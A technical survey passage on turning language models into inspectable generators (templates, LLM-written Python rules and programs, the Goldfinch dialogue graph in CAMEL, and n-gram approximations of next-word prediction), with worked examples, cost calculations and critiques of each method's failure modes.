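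BART may also be filtering out some bad templates. If 5.2% of the 472 templates contain a leftover value, about 25 are faulty. Yet an automatic check for unsupported or contradictory values found no errors in TempLM's restaurant texts, with or without the repair step. BART probably assigns a tiny probability to "Le Jardin is a Chinese restaurant", so the program outputs a different template. Anyone replacing BART with a simple rotation through the templates would need to find and fix those 25 first.

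Lango and Dušek's Python programs avoid this problem because they need no neural network once finished. They also have no step like BART's final comparison, so the code has to contain every decision about wording.

### Templates without the probabilities

TempLM's scoring requires the model's probability for any sentence the builder wants to test. This is easy to compute when the model's weights are available, but many commercial services don't provide it. That may be one reason other systems use different methods to accept or reject templates.

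The cheapest approach is to make one template for each kind of fact and barely test it. *ASDOT* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) did this for 4,299 predicates. It had GPT-3 turn one triple per predicate into a short sentence, then replaced the subject and object with gaps to get templates such as "[subject] was born in [object]". The queries cost $23 in total. A second neural model, T5, then merges the filled sentences into a paragraph, so the final wording isn't fixed.

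A template based on a single triple can be wrong for other triples with the same relation. Xiang and colleagues point out that "time" means a release date in (Fearless, time, 2008), where Fearless is an album, but a world record in (100 metres, time, 9.58). If the program picked the album triple, its template would turn the other triple into "100 metres was released in 9.58." TempLM would probably reject this template if both triples were in the same group, because the sentence about 100 metres is so improbable.

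*ASPIRO* (Vejvar and Fujimoto, 2023) has language models write the templates directly, so delexicalising is unnecessary. A short program checks that each template has exactly one gap for the subject, exactly one for the object and no others. If a template fails, the program sends it back to a language model with a list of the errors. With Xiang and colleagues' prompt, GPT-3 produced 719 faulty templates for the same 4,299 predicates. Up to five retries with GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced the number to 239.

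A better first prompt helped even more than retrying. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 996 faulty templates with the old prompt, and 497 remained after five retries. A new prompt, which asked for a structured answer with some intermediate fields, produced only 194 before any retries. Vejvar and Fujimoto ran each experiment once, but the gap is large. Some templates still fail after every retry, and Vejvar and Fujimoto consider a general backup template essential in a production system.

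The check on gaps doesn't test whether a template has the right meaning. For the triple (Mario, creator, Shigeru Miyamoto), the template "[subject] created [object]" has the right gaps but reverses the relation, stating that Mario created Shigeru Miyamoto. Vejvar and Fujimoto added a second check, which compares the template's words with the predicate and prompts a model again if the score is below 0.7. This check reduced the gap errors a little further but barely changed the scores for text quality, and it seemed to make the templates vaguer. They acknowledge that the system has no specific safeguard against reversed relations.

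More recent templates can also do calculations. *FACTS* (Yuan, Shabani and Liu, 2025) answers questions about tables with a database query and a text template that can include conditions and loops. The language model that writes them is given the names and types of the columns but not the data. The program runs each query on the real table and returns any errors to the model to correct. Three language models also vote on whether each part is acceptable. When GPT-4o-mini wrote everything in one attempt, 83.2% of the queries ran, and with the full process all of them did. The finished template works for any table with the same columns, so it can produce the same kind of summary for a hundred tables without further calls to a language model.

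Neither Vejvar and Fujimoto nor Yuan, Shabani and Liu compared their checks with TempLM's scoring, so it is hard to say which catches more mistakes. Running a query reveals faults that probabilities could miss, such as a column that doesn't exist. But a template can run without errors and still be wrong. One example in *FACTS* lists the three savings accounts with the highest balances. It has a separate message for an empty result, but otherwise the text always begins "The three accounts", even if the bank has only two. A test with a two-row table would expose this mistake, which a successful run on a large table would miss.

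## Having a language model write the generator as code

A template that can count and loop is already a small program, so a builder can also ask the language model for ordinary code. Warczyński and colleagues had a language model write thousands of small Python rules, and Lango and Dušek had one write whole programs. Neither method needs the teacher model's probabilities.

### Rules that imitate human texts

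Warczyński and colleagues go through the training examples one at a time. Each example consists of some triples and a human-written text. If the collection already has a rule for that combination of predicates, such as food plus area, the program moves on. Otherwise it does the following:

1. It gives the triples and the text to the teacher model, which writes a Python rule to turn one into the other.
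2. It runs the rule on the same triples.
3. If the output is within an edit distance of 5 of the human text, it adds the rule to the collection.
4. If not, it sends the rule back to the model for repair, at most twice.
5. If the repairs fail as well, it starts again with a fresh rule, once.

Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. A limit of 5 allows a stray comma or a missing "the", but it doesn't measure whether the meaning is the same. If the correct sentence is "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant", the test rejects "Aromi is a Chinese eatery", which is seven edits away, but accepts "Aromi is not a Chinese restaurant", which is four edits away. A model with the right sentence in its prompt will hardly ever add a "not". But the test would also accept a wrong digit in a number that the rule calculates, because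 that is only one edit.

The test also makes the rules include whatever the human author added. If the text for Aromi had praised its dumplings, which appear nowhere in the triples, a faithful rule would fail because leaving them out takes more than five edits, while a rule with "famous for its dumplings" among its fixed words would pass. The teacher model's usual wording has little effect, because the model writes code to reproduce wording that comes from people.

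When new triples arrive, a selector looks for a rule that fits their exact combination of predicates. If there is none, it splits the input greedily, taking the rule that covers the most triples and repeating the search with the rest. For example, if the collection has one rule for food plus area and another for near, Aromi's three triples produce "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant in the city centre. Aromi is near the Crown Plaza Hotel." Both sentences are true, but they read stiffly together because each rule was fitted to a separate text.

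If no rule covers a triple, a default rule prints its subject, predicate and object in a row, producing text such as "Aromi near the Crown Plaza Hotel." This keeps the fact but isn't a complete sentence.

Greedy splitting is fast because it never revisits a choice, but it can miss a better split. Suppose the input has a food, an area, a nearby landmark and a price, and the collection has three rules: one for food, area and near together, one for food and area, and one for near and price. The selector picks the rule that covers three triples, which leaves the price to the default rule, so the text ends with "Aromi price cheap." The other two rules would have covered all four triples in two proper sentences.

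The 3,408 rules from the WebNLG training data took about seven seconds each to write, including the repairs. Half of the rules have five lines or fewer, and the longest has 51.

Many combinations of predicates never occur in the training data, so Warczyński and colleagues also created synthetic examples using a graph-clustering algorithm that groups closely connected facts. These yielded about 110,000 more rules but raised BLEU by only 0.3%. Perhaps the original rules already matched most of the test inputs, or splitting an input worked about as well as having a special rule for it. Either way, I doubt the gain justifies maintaining 32 times as many rules.

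### One program for each subject

Lango and Dušek start from a knowledge graph, which is a large set of linked triples, and use no human texts. They divide the work into five roles, each with its own prompt:

- The test engineer invents test inputs. The prompt lists every predicate in the graph with one triple as an example and asks for 50 inputs at a time, each with a matching text. The program discards inputs with unknown predicates and repeats the request until every predicate has at least three tests. It never compares anything with the invented texts. Asking for them simply makes the invented triples more plausible.
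- The architect designs the program as a list of functions, with the purpose, inputs and outputs of each, but writes no code. Lango and Dušek fix only the main class and the function that starts it.
- The engineer writes the functions one by one, with the design and the code so far in the prompt.
- The evaluator runs the program on each test, with a time limit. A language model then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the text expresses every fact, adds nothing, and is fluent and free of repetition.
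- The analyst works out why tests failed, and decides whether to rewrite particular functions or start again with a new design.

In outline, the loop looks like this:

```
tests   = invent_tests(predicates, example_triples)
design  = make_design(predicates)
program = write_functions(design)

repeat until the iteration limit:
    failures = []
    for each test:
        run the program on the test
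        if it crashes, times out or gets a "no" from the judge:
            add the test to failures
        if there are 5 failures:
            stop testing
    if failures is empty:
        return program
    decision = analyse(design, program, failures)
    if decision is "redesign":
        design  = make_design(predicates, decision.feedback)
        program = write_functions(design)
    else:
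        rewrite only the functions that decision names
```

The loop ends when the program passes every test or after a set number of iterations, which was 25 for most models and 10 for GPT-4.1. Lango and Dušek ran the whole process three times per model and kept the program that passed the most tests, so the kept program could still fail some of them. Passing a test also doesn't guarantee a good sentence, because the judge is a language model and can approve a bad one.

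Stopping at five failures saves time when a draft is hopeless, but it also limits the analyst to five faults per round, even if there are fifty. When the engineer rewrites a function, the prompt forbids changes to any other function. This keeps repairs small, and the next round of tests may catch a repair that breaks something else.

The full WebNLG graph is too big for one program, so Lango and Dušek built one for each subject category. The 16 programs average 168 lines, or roughly 2,700 lines in total. They compare this with the more than 113,000 rules of the earlier method, which is a little unfair, since 3,408 of those rules produced nearly all the output. Even so, 3,408 rules of about five lines each come to some 17,000 lines. But a reader can understand each small rule by itself, whereas a function in a longer program may depend on several others.

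Lango and Dušek also compared the scores of the two methods, with slightly different versions of Llama writing the code for each. The older rules scored higher on BLEU (0.328 against 0.286), but the new programs did better on the other three measures. One would expect rules that copy human wording to do better on BLEU.

### A small program, line by line

The following program describes a restaurant from its triples. It is much simpler than Lango and Dušek's typical programs but works in a similar way.

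```python
def describe(triples):
    name = triples[0].subject
    facts = {t.predicate: t.object for t in triples}
    text = f"{name} is a restaurant"
    if "food" in facts:
        article = "an" if facts["food"][0] in "AEIOU" else "a"
        text = f"{name} is {article} {facts['food']} restaurant"
    if "area" in facts:
        text += f" in the {facts['area']}"
    if "near" in facts:
        text += f" near {facts['near']}"
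    return text + "."
```

The braces in a line such as `f"{name} is a restaurant"` mark gaps, which Python fills with the current values. For Aromi's three triples, the program goes through these steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the subject of the first triple | name is "Aromi" |
| Store each object under its predicate | food: Chinese; near: the Crown Plaza Hotel; area: city centre |
| Write the basic sentence | "Aromi is a restaurant" |
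| There is a food, and "C" is not a vowel | article is "a" |
| Replace the sentence | "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant" |
| There is an area | add " in the city centre" |
| There is a landmark | add " near the Crown Plaza Hotel" |
| Add the full stop | "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant in the city centre near the Crown Plaza Hotel." |

The program now writes "an Italian restaurant" and skips the area phrase when the area is missing. Its three conditions handle all seven possible combinations of these facts. With whole-sentence rules, a builder would need seven rules or have to accept some split sentences.

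The program's third line also has a serious fault, because it stores facts by predicate and ignores their subjects. If the input includes a fourth triple, (the Crown Plaza Hotel, area, riverside), the hotel's area overwrites the restaurant's. The output becomes "Aromi is a Chinese restaurant in the riverside near the Crown Plaza Hotel." The grammar is slightly off, but the bigger problem is that the sentence gives the hotel's area as the restaurant's. The sentence is unfaithful to the input even though every value in it comes from the input. Code that rearranges facts can make this error, unlike a filled template for a single restaurant.

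Lango and Dušek warn in their prompts about inputs like this, where the subject of one triple is the object of another. Their programs typically begin by grouping triples by subject, which would keep the two areas apart. The small program would also mishandle a second food, silently replacing "Chinese" with "Thai". To fix this, it could store a list of values for each predicate and use a few more lines to join them with "and". Real programs reach 168 lines largely through additions like these.

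### Design, tests and the choice of teacher

Using Qwen 2.5 72B as the teacher model, Lango and Dušek replaced two parts of the process, one at a time, to find out which parts matter. In one version they replaced the architect with a fixed design by a person, and in the other they replaced the invented tests with examples from the WebNLG training set.

| Version | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Full process | 0.331 | 0.119 |
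| Fixed human design | 0.323 | −0.010 |
| Training examples as tests | 0.309 | 0.071 |

The fixed design lowered BLEURT far more, but the other change lowered BLEU more, so it is unclear which matters more. The result also doesn't show that language models design better programs than people do, because the human design was fixed, while the architect could produce a new design for each subject and revise it after failed tests. A person with the same freedom might have done as well or better.

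More surprisingly, invented tests beat real examples. One likely reason is that every predicate had at least three invented tests, while a sample of real data may contain hundreds of birthplaces and hardly any of the rarer facts. Builders with real data could probably get the same benefit by choosing examples so that each predicate appears several times. Tests chosen one predicate at a time might still miss faults that appear only when two particular facts occur together.

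The teacher model also made a large difference. The last row of this table gives Llama 3.3's scores when it wrote the texts itself, without a program.

| Source of the text | BLEU | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Program by GPT-4.1 | 0.393 | 0.184 |
| Program by Qwen 3 235B | 0.394 | 0.177 |
| Program by Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.331 | 0.119 |
| Program by Llama 3.3 70B | 0.286 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.3 70B directly | 0.362 | 0.106 |

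On these data, Llama 3.3 was better at writing sentences than at writing a program to produce them, but on OpenDialKG its program outscored its own text on both measures. The first result may be due to the fact that a program has to anticipate inputs its author hasn't seen. Qwen 3 came close to GPT-4.1 on WebNLG, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a generator with a model on their own machines. Coding models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so the weaker results are probably a poor guide to what a builder would get today.

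### What it costs to build and run

The programs GPT-4.1 wrote generated text for the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on one CPU. This is slightly slower than the older collection of small rules, but about 35 times as fast as BART on a GPU. These timings exclude loading a model into memory, and including it would widen the gap with BART.

The cost of writing the code comes first, so the saving depends on how often the generator runs. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, give a simple formula for the break-even point:

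uses needed = cost of writing the code / (cost per use of the model − cost per use of the code)

Their own system writes code for business workflows. In one test, it had to choose the right software function for a request and fill in the details. Writing the code took 9,600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while calling the model directly took 552 tokens per request. The finished code uses no tokens, so writing it takes fewer tokens overall after about 17 requests. The code also answered in 4.5 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for the model.

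A similar calculation applies to Warczyński and colleagues' rules. Writing them took almost 14 hours of processor time on two graphics processors. Prompting Llama for the whole test set takes one graphics processor a little under two hours, so the rules save processor time overall after about eight test sets. A company that describes every restaurant in a country once a week would soon reach that point. Someone with a single batch of a few hundred records would do better to prompt the model and check the results. Neither calculation includes the time people spend on checking and repairs, which may well exceed the processor time.

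Trooskens and colleagues, most of whom work for the company XY.AI Labs, also report that 16 of 400 attempts produced code that gave wrong answers. In all 16 cases the code had valid syntax and ran without errors, and only a comparison with known correct answers exposed the failures. A text generator seldom has a single correct answer to compare with, which is why Lango and Dušek need a judge instead.

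The savings also depend on tidy input. On 5,680 invoices with scanning errors and many different layouts, code that searched for fixed text patterns got 20.3% of key fields right, compared with 80.0% for a language model. Trooskens and colleagues matched the model's score with code that fixed only the order of the steps and called a model for each field. Restaurant records and triples don't require these calls, because someone has already extracted the facts.

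### How the code goes wrong

One characteristic failure is a value copied into the code. Imagine that the teacher model writes this rule for food plus area:

```python
def food_and_area(triples):
    name = triples[0].subject
    return f"{name} is a Chinese restaurant in the city centre."
```

The output for Aromi is perfect, with an edit distance of zero, but the output for Le Jardin, a French restaurant by the river, gets both facts wrong. This is another leftover value. Warczyński and colleagues test each rule only on the example that produced it, so they have no step like TempLM's scoring to catch the error. One of their published rules has such a fault, with the phrase "world wide web" written into the code.

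A quick check would catch most of these. It would replace each value in the triples with another of the same type, run the rule again and look for the old values in the output. Lango and Dušek's tests unintentionally do something similar, because they use each predicate at least three times, usually with different values.

Unseen predicates are another weakness. Warczyński and colleagues' system has no rules for them and falls back on the default, so a new fact about a restaurant's prices might come out as "Aromi priceRange cheap." The small program above leaves the price out. Its text reads better, but the omission is worse because an editor will notice the clumsy sentence and may overlook the missing fact. One extra line could check the input's predicates against a list of known ones and send any others to a person.

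Lango and Dušek expect their programs to handle new values, but only with the predicates in the original graph. If a supplier renames "near" to "nearby", the predicate is new to the program even though the facts are the same. This is easier to fix than with the older method, because a builder can add the new triples to the graph and run the process again without finding or commissioning human-written texts.

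Dates can crash a program, as they did with some of Lango and Dušek's programs. Code that turns "1810-03-01" into "1 March 1810" usually begins by splitting the date into year, month and day. If the next file gives the date as "March 1, 1810", the split fails. Unless the code handles the resulting Python error, the program produces no text, not even for facts unrelated to dates.

Lango and Dušek's tests were unlikely to reveal the problem, because the test engineer's prompt contains only one example triple per predicate. If that example has a date, most of the dates invented for the tests will probably use the same format. A careful programmer would make the code print a date unchanged when it can't interpret it, so that the program still produces text, even if the text might be a little untidy. Some of the programs also import outside libraries, for instance to spell out numbers, and these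 need to stay at a fixed version so that the same input keeps giving the same text.

### Testing each rule on all the data

The copied-value fault comes from judging a rule by a single example. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) describes a system that avoids this fault and also asks a language model for one Python rule at a time. Its rules classify records or extract values from documents, such as a blood reading from a patient's notes. Although they don't generate text, the system's way of accepting and rejecting rules would suit a text generator too.

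In each round, the program shows the model a sample of examples, favouring those that the existing rules get wrong. The model writes a rule that either returns a value or abstains. The program then runs the rule on the full training set and adds up two quantities. The first, p, is the total weight of the examples for which the rule returns the right value, and q is the total weight of those for which it returns a wrong one. It keeps the rule only if p is greater than q, and gives it a confidence of

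α = ½ log((p + ε) / (q + ε))

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If p is 0.20 and q is 0.05, α is about 0.69. The program then halves the weight of each example that the rule got right and doubles the weight of each one it got wrong, before rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The next sample will therefore contain more of the mistakes. When several rules return different values for the same document, the value with the highest total confidence wins.

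A rule that always returned "Chinese" would be kept only if Chinese restaurants made up more than half of the total weight. For text generation, a builder could run each new rule on every record with the right fields and count how many outputs contain the correct values. Running the rules takes only seconds.

Kumar and colleagues also found that putting more examples in the prompt did not help. On tabular data, raising the sample from 100 examples to 200 or 400 increased the error rate by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. It worked better to keep the sample small and add statistics that ordinary code had computed from the full data. For a text generator, a list of all the date formats in a file might likewise help more than another hundred records.

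Their default model was the fast, inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its extraction rules were comparable to those that people had built interactively with Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model. This differs from Lango and Dušek's experience with weaker teachers, possibly because writing a single rule with a clear score is much easier for a model than designing a whole program. The tasks are too different to be sure, but a builder with only a small model might try small rules first.

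### A person in place of the judge

Simonazzi and Dal Palù built the most direct successor in text generation, a Prolog system in which a person approves each new rule. They object that systems like the two Python ones often rely heavily on neural components, which limits any guarantee of correctness. This is a fair description of how the code is produced, since a language model both writes and judges Lango and Dušek's programs. But it doesn't apply to the finished code, which contains no neural network and which a person could review as thoroughly as the Prolog.

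Simonazzi and Dal Palù prompt a language model for new rules in two ways. In the first, they give it a particular sentence, such as "The first series is greater than the second series", and ask for a general pattern behind it. This produced the alternative "The first series surpasses the second series". In the second, they give it the list of existing rules and ask what is missing, which leads to broader rules, such as one for switching between active and passive sentences.

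One of their published excerpts shows how much it can matter that a person checks the code. The rule rewrites "A is greater than B" as "B is less than A" by swapping the two things and exchanging "greater" for "less", or the reverse. For any other comparison, it swaps the two things but keeps the comparing word. That is correct for "equal to", but if the system ever passed it "A is faster than B", the rule would return "B is faster than A". A person can see the mistake by reading three lines of code, but a test set with only "greater", "less" and "equal" would never reveal it.

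## Turning a chatbot model into an editable dialogue graph

A scripted chatbot needs responses to messages that nobody can list in advance. In *Dialogue Distillery*, Chi, Kim and colleagues address this by using a language model to guess what users might say and to write a fixed response to each guess. Their method, Goldfinch, was part of Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford chatbot that talked to Amazon's Alexa customers in 2023 as an entry in a university competition.

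The teacher model is GPT-3, with GPT-3.5 for follow-up questions. Goldfinch keeps the teacher's finished sentences but doesn't use its probabilities. The result is a graph of scripted turns, stored as text files that a person can edit.

### Widening: one question, fifty responses

Each node of the graph contains a question for the user and a set of possible responses to the user's answer. Widening a node means adding responses. For a question like "What's a city you enjoy visiting?", it works as follows:

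1. GPT-3 plays the user. Each prompt describes one persona, such as a lonely 70-year-old with stories to tell or a ten-year-old who likes television, and asks for ten replies. This produces about 200 replies in total.
2. The program groups the replies. Those that name the same thing in Wikipedia, such as Paris, go together. For subjects that Wikipedia may not cover, such as a YouTuber, a language model names the topic, and topics that recur often enough become groups. A clustering algorithm sorts the remaining replies by similarity of meaning and decides for itself how many groups to make.
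3. GPT-3 writes several candidate responses to each group, and the program keeps the most frequent one. This is a rough way of finding the most probable response without computing any probabilities.
4. The program adds each response to the node's file, with an entry condition that determines when to use it.

One round typically yields about 50 responses. *Project Goldfinch*, an account by the project's research lead, gives 50 to 60, plus a default for everything else. It also describes adding real users' most common replies for busy nodes, whereas Chi and colleagues write that their pipeline used no user data. Real replies would be better material, since simulated users' replies are limited to what GPT-3 predicts people will say.

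The entry conditions have to sort replies that nobody has seen before. If the group is about Paris, the condition simply checks whether the current topic is Paris. Groups with a topic that Wikipedia lacks get a keyword search. For the rest, Goldfinch uses naive Bayes, an old statistical method that scores each group c by the words in the reply:

score(c) = Σ_j log[(1 + n_cj) / (N_c + d)]

Here j runs over the words in the reply, n_cj is the number of example sentences in the group that contain word j, N_c is the number of sentences in the group, and d is the vocabulary size. The extra 1 prevents a single unfamiliar word from ruling out a group.

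Suppose there are ten sentences from people who dislike travel, ten from people who love beaches, and a vocabulary of 100 words. "Hate" occurs in four sentences from the first group and none from the second. Its fraction is 5/110 for the first group and 1/110 for the second, so the word makes the first group five times as likely as the second. An editor can look up these counts and add example sentences to change them. But the method ignores word order, so "I'd hate to stay at home" also counts towards the people who dislike travel.

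The topic check is less transparent than it looks because a neural network determines which Wikipedia entry a reply refers to. If it links a mention of Paris Hilton to the entry for the city, an editor will find nothing wrong in the file.

### What a person can edit

The files are in CAMEL, a language that the Stanford team designed for the purpose. CAMEL is declarative, meaning that the author states what the bot should say under which conditions, without spelling out the steps for getting there. Here is an invented node in slightly simplified CAMEL:

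```
<ENTRY_CONDITIONS>
IS_NONE(State.favorite_city)

<PROMPTS>
Prompt ask_city [ ] {
    "What's a city you enjoy visiting?"
}

<SUBNODES>
Subnode paris [ IS_EQUAL(State.CurrentTopic.name, @constant("Paris")) ] {
    - "Good choice! The museums alone could fill a week."
}
Subnode stays_home [ IS_TRUE(Flags.PLACES__stays_home) ] {
    - "Fair enough, home is comfortable."
}
Subnode anything_else [ ] {
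    - @neural_generation()
}
```

The bot may ask the question only if it has not recorded a favourite city. Each response has its condition in square brackets, which are empty if there is no condition. Responses can also contain gaps for the program to fill, for example with an ingredient it looks up in a food database. In earlier versions of Chirpy Cardinal, nodes were written in Python and repeatedly crashed when they ran in an unexpected order. Team members who had never programmed could easily write CAMEL nodes.

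Some faults are obvious in this format. In a published node about Harry Potter, the bot says it shares the user's favourite book, whichever one the user names. Anyone who reads the condition can see this and decide whether it matters.

For less obvious faults, the team wrote a linter, a program that checks the files before the chatbot goes live. It confirms that every command exists, that every response produces text, and that no rule relies on a stored fact that might be missing. For example, it would flag a response that used the name of the favourite city without first checking that one was stored, because the bot could crash. At one point the linter reported 240 errors, though some may have been false alarms, because the published sample output consists largely of requests to check something by hand. The linter doesn't test whether a response makes sense.

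### Deepening, and how the graph grows

Widening prepares the bot for one answer. Deepening continues the conversation by adding a follow-up question to each response. The language model gets the whole conversation so far. If the user named something, it writes a specific question, perhaps about a favourite museum in Paris. Otherwise, it writes a more general one. Each follow-up question is a new node, which the builder can widen in turn.

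With 50 responses per question, the numbers soon get out of hand:

| Scripted turn | Questions | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 125,000 |

In general, n responses per question lead to n^k responses at turn k. A language model could write 125,000 sentences, but a person reading one every ten seconds would need almost 350 hours to get through them. Three full turns from a single opening question would also take 2,551 nodes, almost as many as the 2,859 in all of Chirpy Cardinal.

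Chi and colleagues therefore stop after two scripted questions by default and let a neural model write the next reply. They also switch off follow-ups that users rarely reach and expand popular ones, a practice they call selective deepening. For example, they added turns to the Harry Potter node because so many people talked about it. They made these changes by hand, using records of real conversations, so developers of a new chatbot with no users would have to start by guessing.

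*Rushes* (2026) makes a similar choice in advance, for branching stories that a language model writes. The player picks from a few buttons, so the paths multiply far more slowly. The program also sets a maximum depth and calculates how many variations to write at each level:

variations = ⌈√(expected players / options^(depth + 1))⌉ − 1

The half-brackets mean rounding up. With 10,000 expected players and three options, the formula gives 57 variations at depth 0, six at depth 4 and none from depth 8 onwards, where there are more paths than players.

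Chirpy Cardinal also needs fewer nodes because their order isn't fixed. Any node whose conditions hold can come next, and the program picks one at random, strongly favouring those written for the current subject. One node about pizza can therefore be used in every conversation that turns to pizza. According to *Elsewise* (2026), interactive fiction writers moved from explicit branches to self-contained "storylets" partly to escape the same explosion, but this made it harder to anticipate every possible sequence. Chirpy Cardinal's editors have that problem too, because a file shows what the bot will say at one point but not what the user will have heard just before.

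### Where the neural model takes over

When no scripted response fits, BlenderBot, a neural model with 3 billion weights, writes the reply. Chi and colleagues also schedule neural turns. They found that heavily scripted conversations were precise but "jerky", and the bot moved on quickly without seeming to listen. When too much of the text was neural, the bot responded to the user but the conversation seemed to lack direction.

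The scripts cover narrow questions far better than open conversation. After the opening question about food, nodes written for particular subjects handled 78% of the replies that named something the program recognised, compared with 17% across all nodes.

Another part of the project shows how hard users are to predict. Kingfisher predicts the user's next reply while the user is still listening or thinking, so that a larger, slower model can prepare an answer. On a test set of short, passive replies, its predictions were correct 25% of the time, compared with 15% for always guessing "yes" and "yeah".

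### Did the generated graph improve conversations?

Goldfinch produced more than 2,000 nodes. From March to June 2023, conversations that reached its general nodes, on places and relaxation, had an average user rating of 3.59, compared with 3.24 for those that didn't. This is encouraging, but the team didn't assign users at random. People who were enjoying themselves may have talked for longer and so had more chances to reach a generated node. A topic on aliens, which the bot normally raised only after 30 turns, averaged 3.77 in a later period, probably partly because users who were still talking by then tended to be enjoying the conversation.

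Chi and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to compare conversations. They used it to write 100 replies to the question about cities, then ran each reply through the generated node and an older handwritten one. GPT-3.5 compared each pair three times and chose the generated version in 183 of 300 comparisons. In a second test, on relaxation, it chose scripted follow-ups over neural ones in 25 of 36 comparisons.

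The judge was not very consistent. It gave the same verdict all three times for 45 of the 100 pairs in the first test and 7 of the 12 in the second. Tossing a coin would give three matching verdicts for about a quarter of the pairs. The reported p-value for the second test, 0.0098, matches the result of treating all 36 verdicts as independent, although they come from only 12 pairs. A model closely related to the teacher wrote the test replies, so they were probably easier for the graph to handle than real users' replies would be.

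Amazon Science reports that the Stanford team won the competition's prize for scientific innovation. The overall prize went to *GauchoChat* (2023), which used a generative language model as its main source of responses. This suggests that a mostly neural chatbot could already please users in 2023, though it isn't a test of scripts against neural text, because the two chatbots differed in many other ways. Language models have improved greatly since then, so a comparison with BlenderBot is now weak evidence about whether scripted small talk is worth the effort. Scripting is easier to justify where somebody needs to approve the wording in advance.

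### Language models that write agents in 2026

Companies now have language models write conversational agents in declarative languages, but a neural model often still writes what these agents say. Salesforce's Agent Script, generally available since February 2026, is an example. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics*, some lines are logic that runs the same way every time, while others are instructions to a language model, which determines the response to the customer. In Salesforce's bank transfer example, the model can't start the transfer until ordinary code has checked the accounts and the amount. A person reading the script can therefore tell exactly when money may move, but not what sentences the customer will see. Goldfinch does nearly the opposite, fixing the sentences but leaving their order fairly flexible.

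*AgentScript-Eval* (2026) measures how well language models write and repair Agent Script. Its 100 tasks are to write 30 new agents from descriptions, debug 40 broken ones and improve 30 working ones. The test compiles each program and runs it through scripted conversations, where the program must pass every check on which actions the agent takes, what it stores and how it responds.

Of the five models that had one attempt without examples, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 25%. None of the five wrote a new agent that passed. The table shows how Opus 4.8 did with more help.

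| Help for Opus 4.8 | Programs that compile | All tasks passed | New agents passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Two example programs | 60% | 21% | 10% |
| Can compile, run and revise | 64% | 33% | 16.7% |
| The same, plus the best guidance | 98% | 37% | 10% |

Being able to compile and run the program helped a lot. Good guidance then removed nearly all the compilation errors, but many agents still behaved wrongly. One typical fault is a setting that makes the agent ask for permission just to look something up. Another is storing two results in each other's variables. Programs with these faults still compile, and a check like CAMEL's linter might well pass them.

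The zero for new agents is partly due to a harsh test, since the models had to write in a language that is absent from public code, without any help with its syntax. But the models that could revise their programs could also run them against the same checks that determined their score, so 37% may overstate how well they would do on conversations they hadn't seen. With only 30 new agents, the difference between 16.7% and 10% is two programs.

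Prescribing a program's structure in the prompt can help a language model write code in an unfamiliar language. *CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn flowcharts into Colang, NVIDIA's language for controlling chatbots. When GPT-4o had only the flowchart and extracts from the manual, the chatbots scored 36.6 out of 100 for choosing the right next action. The score rose to 56.1 when the prompt also prescribed the structure, a loop that records what the user has said and then works through a series of conditions. Rounds of corrections raised it to 58.5. These chatbots mostly reply with templates, as Goldfinch's do, but a language model still interprets what the user says. When Shayanfar and colleagues removed the conditions and let that model choose each action, the score fell to 47.4.

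*CHATDIFY* (2026) also divides the work into steps. Models lay out a graph, then fill in each node's settings, and finally produce code for Dify, a platform for building chatbots and other applications. Goldfinch relied on its teacher even less, since GPT-3 apparently wrote only the sentences and the program assembled the CAMEL around them.

Another option is to use a language that models already know. In *Agent Behavior as Code*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have a model write a Python program that runs the agent and can call a model where necessary. On customer-service conversations for a telecoms company, their system succeeded on all four attempts for 71.9% of tasks, compared with 47.4% for an agent that used the same model to decide every step. It also cost about a thirteenth as much. On airline conversations, it was again much cheaper but not significantly more reliable (60% against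 58%).

Before accepting a program, Qi and colleagues change the details of the task and check that the output changes accordingly, which should catch values copied into the code. But readable procedures don't help every model. *Compile, Then Page* (2026) converted written customer service procedures into programs that guide a language model through a conversation. Two strong models performed better with these programs, but weaker ones did worse.

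## Approximating a model's next-word predictions with rules

Templates, small programs and dialogue graphs all need limited input, such as a fixed set of fields or answers to a question the bot has just asked. A language model can continue any text one word at a time, whether it is a recipe, a contract or an unfinished story, so rules that replace the model itself would have to predict the next word after any text.

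*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how closely simple counting rules match a language model's next-word predictions. Most experiments used a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 160 million weights. Nguyen trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, then repeated the main tests with a 1.4-billion-weight model trained on Wikipedia.

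### Keep, drop or wildcard

Each rule uses up to seven of the most recent words. (Strictly, the rules work on tokens, but whole words are easier to follow.) It turns them into a search pattern by doing one of three things with each word:

- It keeps the word, so the pattern must contain it.
- It drops the word and closes the gap.
- It replaces the word with a wildcard, so that any word can stand in that place.

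The program then finds the pattern in the model's training text and counts what came next. If C is the context and t is a candidate for the next word, the rule's prediction is

R(t | C) = count(pattern followed by t) / count(pattern followed by anything)

Take the context "the tired dog". The counts in this table are invented, and the fractions in brackets are the resulting probabilities.

| Rule | Pattern | Followed by anything | By "slept" | By "barked" |
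|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three words | the tired dog | 8 | 6 (0.75) | 1 (0.13) |
| Drop "tired" | the dog | 2,000 | 100 (0.05) | 600 (0.30) |
| Wildcard for "tired" | the [any word] dog | 500 | 40 (0.08) | 100 (0.20) |
| Keep only "dog" | dog | 5,000 | 200 (0.04) | 1,000 (0.20) |

The first rule uses the most information but is based on only eight examples. Dropping "tired" gives plenty of examples but loses the reason this dog might sleep. The wildcard is a compromise because it matches brown dogs, old dogs and hungry dogs, but not dogs with no adjective.

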